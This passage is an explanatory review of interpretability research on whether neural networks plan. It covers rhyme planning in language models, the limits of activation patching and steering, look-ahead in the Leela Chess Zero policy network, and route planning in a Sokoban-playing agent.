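Planning doesn't require pre-caching either. When a representation of "accountant" causes a model to write "an", it helps predict the next token, so even a myopic model could learn to form it. The representation fits Wu and colleagues' definition of a breadcrumb, but it is also part of a plan under Hanna and Ameisen's definition. Conversely, an early representation of "Austin" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" looks like pre-caching but probably isn't planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

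The myopia gap is also an average over a whole body of text, so it can show that preparing for later tokens is worthwhile in general, but not whether a model prepared for the end of a particular sentence.

### Reading what a model is disposed to say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a decoder based on cause and effect, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For every layer *ℓ*, the researchers computed

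*J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*,*t*</sub>]

Here *h*<sub>*ℓ*,*t*</sub> stands for the activations at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, and *h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> for those in the last layer at the same or a later position. E is the average over positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying a set of activations by *J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>, and then by the model's unembedding matrix, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means activations of this kind tend to make the model produce that token, immediately or later.

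The lens is not trained to find a particular fact, so it cannot learn the answer the way a probe can. An older tool, the tuned lens, is trained to match the model's eventual output. In a comparison of the two, the tuned lens tended to produce the final answer early and miss the steps leading to it.

The Jacobian lens can find planned words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the line "The soldier marched into the night," and completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, "fight" already scored highly in the lens. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the model will write the word. When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". The model needed to identify the spider to reach its answer, "8", but never wrote the word. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to concentrate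 on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange", which wasn't in the sentence.

The lens cannot by itself distinguish a target from a topic that the model represents. Its scores combine effects on the next token with effects on later ones, so they don't indicate when a word might appear. They also show which concepts are present but not what role each one plays, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge. This makes the soldier couplet ambiguous, because "fight" rhymes with "night" but might also come up in any line about a soldier.

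A high score also doesn't show that the model is using the concept for its current task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in several languages, with different tasks. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" scored highly whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or check it for a change of language. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction in the activations with the "French" one, the model identified the language as French, and its choice of author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

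One way to separate rhyme from topic would be to end the first line in "dawn" but keep the soldier. The score for "fight" should then fall if it depended on the rhyme and stay high if it depended on the soldier. The researchers instead swapped "fight" for "light" in the activations. The model then wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the swap changed both the rhyming word and the word before it.

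## What does it prove to change a network's activations?

Replacing "fight" with "light" in Claude's activations changed the end of its couplet. Interventions like this are the best evidence that a network uses the information researchers can read from its activations, but they can support claims of very different strength. A state is necessary for an output if the network stops producing the output without it. It is sufficient if inserting it into another run makes the network produce the output there. The output is controllable through a state if researchers can produce it by changing that state, even in ways that never occur in the network's own computation. A network plans in ordinary runs, so a claim of planning needs more than controllability.

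### An example with numbers

A hypothetical tiny model ends every couplet with "rabbit" or "light". At the line break it stores three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and it writes "rabbit" if they add up to at least 1 and "light" otherwise. The numbers *a* and *b* are both 1 after a first line ending in "grab it" and both 0 after one ending in "night", while *c* is 0 in both cases.

| Intervention | Total | Last word | Conclusion |
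|---|---|---|---|
| "Grab it" run, with *a* from the "night" run | 1 | rabbit | *a* is not necessary for "rabbit" |
| "Grab it" run, with *a* and *b* from the "night" run | 0 | light | the model needs at least one of *a* and *b* |
| "Night" run, with *a* from the "grab it" run | 1 | rabbit | *a* is sufficient for "rabbit" |
| "Night" run, with *c* from the "grab it" run | 0 | light | *c* does not carry the rhyme |
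| "Night" run, with 1 added to *c* | 1 | rabbit | the output is controllable through *c* |

The last row shows steering, and the others show patching. Patching *c* has no effect because *c* is 0 in both runs, but steering can give it a value that neither first line produces. A researcher who tried only steering might conclude that the model stores the rhyme in *c*.

If the model needed a total of 2, *a* would be necessary for "rabbit" but not sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares the two arrangements to OR and AND gates, and warns that patching in one direction can miss components that patching in the other would find. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines both directions to tell such arrangements apart.

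The criteria for planning differ in the same way. Nainani and colleagues test for necessity by subtracting a feature, while Ma and Rui test for sufficiency by patching in activations from another couplet. In the tiny model, *a* would pass Ma and Rui's test, but taking it away would not remove "rabbit".

Any such result also depends on the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. Swapping activations between them can show where a model handles the landmark, but not where it identifies the language, because both are in English. In a study of rhyme, the first lines of the two prompts should therefore share a subject, so that the patch changes only the rhyme. The layer matters too, because activations in a late layer already contain the results of earlier ones. Inserting them can restore an output without showing where the model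 selected it.

### Values that never occur naturally

Steering often uses values far outside a network's usual range. In the tiny model, if *a* is set to 0 after "grab it", the model still writes "rabbit", because *b* is still 1. Subtracting 2 from *a* brings the total down to 0, and the model writes "light". This makes *a* look necessary, but only because *a* is now −1, a value it never has in normal operation.

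*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some features by as much as 15. It also shows that patching can produce unnatural values. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius *r* around zero. If a patch combines the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*), the result is (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the circle. In tests of three common methods, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other.

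Giving a network unnatural activations does no harm if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers. It is a serious problem if the new values activate pathways that ordinary inputs don't use, because the output may then change as predicted but for the wrong reason. Removing a feature carries the same risk. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, notes that setting activations to zero always takes a network outside its usual range.

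It helps to vary the strength of an intervention, because an effect that appears close to a feature's natural values is better evidence than one that appears only at a large multiple. It also helps to compare the effect with that of changing random features. Hanna and Ameisen found that setting random features to zero sometimes made a model choose the wrong article, "a" or "an", just as removing planning features did. Multiplying planning features helped the model choose the right article, but multiplying random features did not. The improvement is better evidence than the damage, since many kinds of interference can make a network worse at a task.

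### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Even a patch of moderate size can work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They illustrate it with a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub> have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

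0 × *h*<sub>1</sub> + 2 × *h*<sub>2</sub> + 1 × *h*<sub>3</sub> = *x*

Here *h*<sub>1</sub> varies with the input but has no effect on the output. *h*<sub>2</sub> could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. The signal passes through *h*<sub>3</sub>.

Suppose the network runs on the input 1, and researchers patch in values from a run on 5. Replacing *h*<sub>3</sub> gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> also gives 5. The two runs differ by 4 in *h*<sub>1</sub>, and the patch adds half of that to each of the two units. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch works by activating *h*<sub>2</sub>, which no input ever does, even though it looks as if it had found the signal.

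Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, which completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". They trained a single direction in one of its MLPs to control which name the model preferred. Patching this direction reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching all of the MLP's activations, including that direction, slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also trained a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. Removing the corresponding part of that direction made little difference, and after further tests they accepted it as genuine.

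Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that *h*<sub>3</sub> fails the same check, even though it does carry the signal in the copying network. Some combined changes to *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub> cancel out in the output, so part of the *h*<sub>3</sub> direction counts as having no effect. Without that part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this task, and that three with an effect of this size would reliably change the answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues would regard solid examples of the supposed illusion as interesting discoveries about a network's hidden causal structure.

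The reply shows that removing the ineffective part of a direction is not a reliable check by itself. The comparison with the whole MLP is more informative for a claim of planning. A network may contain pathways through which a plan could act, but it plans only if it uses them in ordinary runs.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general control. Copying all the activations at a position involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes through that position. In a small model that judged film reviews, changing one learned direction in the final activations moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input. This can happen if the rest of the activations push the output in the opposite direction. Across their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the network's own effect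 instead of rewarding larger effects.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related error that does not need a dormant direction. A learned mapping can join a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated one that steers the output. The researchers searched Llama 3.1 for a representation of the carried one in sums such as 27 + 64. By changing activations within a two-dimensional plane, they could make the model answer 81 instead of 91, as if there were nothing to carry. But deleting the plane reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. The plane was enough to control the answer, but the model apparently did not need it to add. The same error could make a model appear to plan a rhyme if a mapping joined a direction for the first line's subject to one that promotes "rabbit".

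### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether a network follows a whole procedure, such as picking a rhyme and then writing a line that leads to it. They map each variable in the procedure, such as the chosen rhyme, onto part of the network's activations. The network implements the procedure if changing each part always has the same effect as changing its variable would have in the procedure.

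Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is empty if the mapping can be any reversible function, because a network that solves a task then counts as implementing every algorithm for that task. The proof mainly assumes that the network's layers preserve all the information in the input, that they can still lead to every output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. In experiments, flexible mappings matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task in 100% of interventions. With only linear mappings, one of these models came close to a perfect match only after it was fully trained.

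With a flexible enough mapping, researchers might also find a planning algorithm in a network that had never learned to write. They might find a plan for a rhyme, or even a search through alternative rhymes.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the proof, and accepts that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but argues that this kind of implementation need not explain much. A good explanation also predicts what a system will do with new inputs. If a child compares relations to tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces, the child should also be able to do this with a pair of arrows. By the same reasoning, a mapping fitted to couplets about animals should work for couplets with other subjects and rhymes.

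The proof does not directly apply to most studies of planning, because they patch whole activations or use single directions. But using a simple mapping is not a complete safeguard, since the mapping in the carrying experiment was linear.

### Wrong labels and missing computation

The evidence from intervening on a feature also depends on the tool that isolates it. Lindsey and colleagues describe their feature labels as very rough. Suppressing a feature labelled "rabbit" could change a line of poetry because the feature also stands for hunger or small animals. Even if the label is correct, we learn little from it about the feature's role. Hanna and Ameisen note that their planning features seem to represent the planned word whether or not the model is planning.

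The features belong to a replacement model, which *Circuit Tracing* describes as a copy of the network with more interpretable components in place of its MLPs. It reuses the network's attention patterns without explaining them, and whatever it fails to reproduce goes into error terms that researchers cannot interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

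*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a more specific fault in the type of replacement they used. In a toy network with a known mechanism, the replacement reproduced the right behaviour but represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. This matters because backward planning is a chain, in which a rhyme leads to a word and that word leads to the words that come before it.

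Lindsey and colleagues tested their explanations on the original model. Their technique holds activations fixed in the layers before a chosen point, which guarantees some agreement with the explanations' predictions. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Researchers can also learn how a feature works by blocking its indirect effects. In the Qwen-3 language models, the "accountant" feature might promote "an" only because its direction happens to be similar to the direction for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting planning features while freezing all other features, so that only direct effects remained. The boost then hurt as often as it helped. The planning features must therefore have worked partly through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

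### When an intervention has no effect

A failed intervention is weak evidence that a network is not planning. In the tiny model, replacing *a* alone does nothing after "grab it", even though *a* holds the rhyme. Heimersheim and Nanda describe similar backups in real networks, where some attention heads take over when researchers disable others. In one study, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled part looked only about a third as important as it was. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that such compensation could have hidden some of the damage from deleting the plane in the carrying experiment.

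Researchers may also have looked in the wrong place or with the wrong tool. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Claude may not have planned, or their tool may have had no feature for the word. Nainani and colleagues searched only a set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token, so a plan could be in what they left out.

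A null result means more if the same method detects a known case in the same network. Patching larger and larger groups of activations also helps. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that replacing every position in a layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, provided the two inputs are the same length. So if changing the input changes the rhyme, the effect must appear at some point as the group grows, and researchers can then narrow down where it comes from.

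### Controls for a planning claim

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with deletion, tests of individual paths, new prompts and control patches on unrelated states. For a claim that a network plans, researchers should report:

- patches in both directions between inputs that differ in the target but share their subject and form
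- the effect of copying all the activations at the same position, next to that of any learned direction
- the effect of changing random features by the same amount
- results for each position and for a range of strengths, including how often the output became nonsense
- how much of the effect remains when they block indirect routes
- results on inputs that they did not use to find the feature or fit the mapping
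- for a null result, a known case that the same method detects

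## Does a chess network look ahead before choosing a move?

Good chess players and conventional chess programs look ahead, so researchers know what look-ahead in chess involves and can test a network for it. Jenner and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero's policy network without the engine's search program. This network gives each legal move a probability. A slightly smaller version, also playing without search, has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

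This network's developers trained it to match the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, without building look-ahead into it. It may have learned to look ahead, or only to recognise the kinds of move that a search tends to favour.

The network's design makes it easier to test for look-ahead. Each square has its own activations, and the network scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, changing the activations at one square should disturb the network's information about one future move.

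### A knight sacrifice

In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6 (column g, row 6) and gives check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens column h. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the knight makes the first move, the pawn the second and the rook the third. Judged by itself, the first move just loses a knight. It wins because the rook can then give checkmate from h4, a square that neither of the first two moves involves.

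Many puzzles are easier than this, because the winning move is an obvious capture. To remove the easy ones, the researchers used a second chess network with 390,000 parameters, while Leela's has 109 million. They kept a puzzle if the small network gave each of the player's winning moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, since otherwise there would be no single third move to look for. This left 22,500 of the 900,000 puzzles from Lichess.

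Activation patching also requires a second board for each puzzle. The researchers generated a few hundred variants of each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. To find changes that mattered for subtle reasons, they looked for variants in which Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10% while the small network's log odds for it hardly fell. Of these, they chose the one that changed the small network's output least. In the knight puzzle, the chosen variant differs at h6. A piece there would stand between the rook on h4 and the black king, so the sacrifice would no longer lead to this checkmate.

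### Changing one square at a time

The researchers patched activations from the variant into the original puzzle, one square and layer at a time, and measured how this changed the log odds of the winning move. The log odds of a move with probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses the strongest of 61 squares in each puzzle, leaving out only the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves.

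The square most sensitive to patching changes between the early and late layers. In the knight puzzle, it is h6 in the early layers, where the two boards differ. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land, and in the late layers it is g6, where the knight is about to land. One would expect this order if the network first worked out something about the rook's move and then used it to score the knight's.

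The opponent's move had no comparable effect, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. One explanation they offer is that suppressing Black's best reply would not make White's first move any worse.

### From the later move to the first

If the network uses information about the third move, some component has to carry it to the first move's target square. An attention head assigns each pair of squares a weight that controls how much information passes from one to the other, so with 64 squares, each head has 4,096 weights. When the researchers patched the network's 360 heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target, which in the knight puzzle would be from h4 to g6.

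Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. That is a large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. But in most puzzles, zeroing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network must often get this information in another way or do without it.

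Other heads may help to work out what a piece could do after it moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights match the way a knight moves, 27 that match the bishop and 29 that match the rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could pick out the squares it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece that had moved from carrying information out of the third move's target square, except back to the square the piece came from. They used only puzzles that continue past the third move, so there were still consequences to work out. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

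The researchers also trained a probe to predict the third move's target square. For each square *y*, it computes the score

(*U* *h*<sub>*y*</sub>) · (*V* *h*<sub>1</sub>)

where *h*<sub>*y*</sub> stands for the activations at *y*, *h*<sub>1</sub> for those at the first move's target, and *U* and *V* for tables of numbers learned in training. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. An attention head calculates its weights in much the same way, and L12H12 gave the researchers the idea for this design. The probe was right in 92% of puzzles after layer 12. The same kind of probe managed only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. That copy also receives the whole board, so the probe could not have worked out most of its answers from the board alone. Like any probe result, though, the 92% carries less weight than the patching.

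### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. In a set of 2,200 longer puzzles, patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that Leela can look ahead about seven moves at most.

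How much a future move matters depends on which squares the moves share. The effect is largest when the opponent has just captured the piece the player last moved and the player now moves to a different square, as in the knight puzzle. It is smallest when the player captures the piece the opponent has just moved. This ordering holds for the third and fifth moves, and partly for the seventh. L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move in some puzzles. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances rather than having learned a separate rule for each.

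The mechanism varies with the type of puzzle, though. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more in longer puzzles that don't end in checkmate. In three-move puzzles where all the target squares differ, no single head stands out.

Jenner and colleagues had tested only the best line of play. To find out whether Leela also represents alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and both had a clear continuation. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. In the knight puzzle, this would be like disturbing h4 and finding that Leela became more likely to choose White's second-best move.

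So two possible futures can affect the same choice. It is less certain that the network compares them. Its move probabilities must add up to one, so weakening one of two leading moves tends to strengthen the other, even if the network scores each line separately. L12H12 seems to handle the two lines independently. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group that Cruz plots.

### When the network overrules its look-ahead

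Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles that Leela fails even though the winning move is its first choice at an intermediate layer. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. To see how the network's preferences develop, they disabled every layer after a chosen one, let the network output a move from what it had computed so far, and repeated this for each layer. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

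The table tracks the winning move in the knight sacrifice puzzle and in a forgotten puzzle where Black can force checkmate in two turns by capturing on f1 with the queen. Layer numbers start at 0.

| After layer | Knight to g6 (solved) | Queen takes on f1 (forgotten) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 45.7% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 10.8% | 51.8% |
| 11 | 35.3% | 60.3% |
| 12 | 53.1% | 88.3% |
| 13 | 33.2% | 30.6% |
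| 14 (final) | 70.7% | 5.8% |

In the second puzzle, Leela's final choice is a quiet queen move to c8, with a probability of 37%, and it loses.

The right move can lead in early layers without the network having calculated it. The queen capture leads after layer 0, when the network has hardly begun to combine information from different squares. Early layers favour captures in general, and this one happens to be right. The jump at layer 12 is more suggestive of look-ahead, because L12H12 operates there. When the researchers set L12H12's weight from the third move's target square to the first move's to zero, the capture's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead was apparently still supporting the move, but too weakly for the network to choose it.

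In the forgotten puzzles, the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. To estimate how often the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching showed a clear effect of the third move and the winning move still ranked first at layer 13. Removing the L12H12 weight displaced the winning move from first place in 29.9% of them. Also removing the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, raised this to 44.4%, while a similar cut to other weights displaced it in only 7.5%. The figures for look-ahead are minimums because the information may also travel by other routes. In many of the other puzzles, however, the network might have reached the right move by a simpler rule.

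The researchers think Leela rejects the solution because it has learned to prefer safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela chooses a quiet move instead. Its late layers increasingly favour moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers steered layer 13 to put less emphasis on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

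Some of this gain probably comes from making the network more aggressive in general. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the same steering solved 34.4% of those it had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier correct answer to recover. The steering gained 519 puzzles but made the network fail 129 that it had previously solved. But random directions helped much less, and other chess concepts had smaller effects, so the preference for safety seems to be part of the cause.

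This preference is useful in ordinary play. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without its last layer 1670. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its weight on average, so the training objective is not the cause of the failures. Leela seems to have learned a habit that works in most games and to apply it in rare positions where it fails. Evidence that a network looks ahead therefore does not guarantee that it will act on what it finds.

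### Calculation or stored patterns?

The researchers chose the 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original set, because they were likely to require look-ahead. The filters used the networks' moves and not their internal states, so this selection doesn't undermine the claim that Leela sometimes looks ahead. But the results provide little evidence about how often it does so in an ordinary game.

The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually capturing the piece there. When Jenner and colleagues analysed the remaining puzzles separately, most effects were weaker but followed the same pattern. L12H12 was the exception. In those puzzles, removing its one special weight had less effect than removing all its other weights, so the evidence about this head applies mainly to sacrifices.

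A harder objection is that Leela might have memorised tactical patterns, much as a player can recognise a knight fork. It could store the knight sacrifice as a list of conditions: the knight can reach g6, a pawn must capture it, a rook can reach h4, and nothing stands on h6. Such a pattern would also make h4 important, and the network would still have to bring information from h4 to g6. The small network helps rule out simple patterns, but Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and could store many patterns that the small network could not.

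Some of the findings fit calculation better than memorisation. The piece-movement heads could work out the consequences of many different moves, and L12H12 does similar work at different distances. Such parts would be less useful in a network that had memorised whole combinations.

Stored patterns explain other findings better than looking ahead does. Cruz constructed puzzles with two different first moves that each forced checkmate in two, which none of Lichess's four million puzzles had. Leela sometimes chose neither move, even when the puzzle was fairly simple. A network that reliably calculated three moves ahead should have found one, although the preference for safety might also explain the failure. Cruz says the evidence is not enough to tell whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns, and suggests testing it on positions absent from its training data or on chess with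 slightly different rules.

A complete description of the algorithm would help settle the question, but nobody has one. The experiments locate information about the rook's move and one route by which that information reaches the knight's move. They don't show how the network arrives at the rook's move or how it identifies the resulting position as good.

It is uncertain whether the network puts a line together from separate moves or recalls it whole, but the answer matters less for look-ahead than it might seem. If a stored pattern favours the knight's move because of where the rook can go next, the network is already using information about a possible future move to choose the present one.

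### Which criteria the network meets

The probe result alone meets the loosest criterion, Maar and colleagues' definition of forward planning, because it shows that Leela's activations encode a later move. The patching results show that Leela's choice of move also depends on that information.

Jenner and colleagues' experiments don't quite meet Ma and Rui's test for a causally active planning site, which requires activations from another input to shift the output toward that input's target. They measured how much less likely the winning move became after they intervened on h4, which shows that Leela's choice depends on the information there. To show that h4 can also carry a different plan, they would have to insert information about another future move and see Leela choose the first move that leads to it.

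Cruz's results on alternative lines are early evidence of something like search, but they do not show that the network evaluates each line and chooses the better one. Whether look-ahead without that step counts as planning is a separate dispute.

Hanna and Ameisen's definition only partly fits chess. It requires a representation of the target to cause both the target and the steps that prepare for it. Leela's representation of the rook's move helps cause the knight's move, which makes the rook's move possible. But the network keeps no activations between turns. After Black captures the knight, Leela computes the rook's move from scratch on the new board, so the earlier representation can affect that move only through its effect on the board.

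## Does a network trained on Sokoban form and follow plans?

Nobody knows how the chess network constructs a line of play, but researchers have learned more about networks that play Sokoban. They can observe a plan forming and changing before the player moves, and they have traced part of the planning procedure to particular weights.

The Sokoban player, or agent, can push one box at a time but cannot pull, so some mistakes are permanent. The small level below has walls all around the edge, one box, and one target, the square where the box has to end up.

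| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | agent | | | | |
| **4** | | box | | | wall |
| **3** | | | wall | wall | |
| **2** | | | | target | |
| **1** | | | | | |

At the start, pushing the box right or down brings it one square closer to the target. But after two pushes to the right, the box is on d4, with walls to its right and below it. The agent can't push it left or up because those walls occupy the squares where it would have to stand, so the level is lost. The solution is to push the box down twice and then right twice. The levels in these studies are larger and usually have four boxes and four targets, so an early push can also block the way to a box that the agent needs later.

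### A network with no planning algorithm

Guez and colleagues called their design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a network with a memory, which learns what to store and what to discard. In a DRC, the memory has the same shape as the board. Each layer keeps 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours using small tables of weights called kernels, which are the same for every square. Each run through the layers is called a tick, and the version that most later studies examine performs three ticks before each move.

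Guez and colleagues gave the DRC no search procedure and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a network plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to reward. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99% of levels it had not seen. A network with a built-in search tree solved 57%, and one that simulates possible futures solved 84%. But the score alone is weak evidence of planning, because a network with a standard image-recognition design and no memory solved 96%.

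The three behavioural signs of planning are more informative. The DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with 34% for the network that simulates futures. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the ones it had trained on, while a smaller DRC did 33.5 points worse. It also solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty when given up to ten thinking steps, in which the agent is held still at the start of a level while the network keeps computing. A simpler LSTM without a board-shaped memory gained nothing from them.

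### Reading a plan from the board

Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. The criteria for planning in language models do not include the second condition.

For each square, their probes predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, or "never" if it won't. In the small level, the correct box predictions at the start are "down" for b4 and b3, "right" for b2 and c2, and "never" for every other square. The researchers found the correct answers by letting the agent finish each level.

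The probes did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the network's activations. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store its prediction about each square in that square's activations.

The probes probably weren't constructing the plans themselves. A decoder that predicts a route one step at a time can use its earlier predictions to work out later ones, so when Arghal and colleagues decoded a language model's route through a maze, they made their decoder predict the whole route at once. The smallest Sokoban probes have even less opportunity to build a route, because each prediction uses the activations at a single square. Yet Bush and colleagues found that the predictions for a whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

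The researchers read the activations after each tick to follow these routes as they developed. Some grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow during the same tick. In one level, the early plan was to push a box down a corridor by the shortest route, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the network initially planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them.

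When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept the old plan. The network also planned routes for boxes on boards with no agent, although in some cases the plan later disappeared.

These are selected examples, mostly from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see. A larger test on 1,000 levels gave similar results, with the decoded plans predicting the agent's later actions steadily better over five thinking steps in each level.

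Results from levels with corridors are consistent with the network building its plan square by square. In these levels, the agent starts next to a box that it can immediately push onto a target, but doing so seals off a corridor with another box and target at the far end. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridors were two squares long and three when they were 14 squares long. The decoded plans showed a route extending from the far end of the corridor towards the entrance. Once the route reached the entrance, the plan changed to move the first box out of the way.

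### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random vectors of similar size.

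| Layer changed | Agent's route | With random directions | Box's route | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes redirected the agent in about 30% of cases, so disturbing the short route can be enough to make the agent take the longer one. But the probe's directions redirected it much more often. They also changed the decoded plan well beyond the altered squares, as we would expect if the network had built a new plan around the change.

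In another experiment, the researchers improved the agent's play on 200 levels with a corridor like the ones above, none of which the network could solve without thinking steps. At the corridor's entrance, they added the direction that represents the agent stepping onto that square. When they did this in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the blocking box aside and solved the level. The representation of a later step had caused the agent to take the earlier step that made the later one possible. This is close to what Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning, and is more direct evidence than the chess experiments provide.

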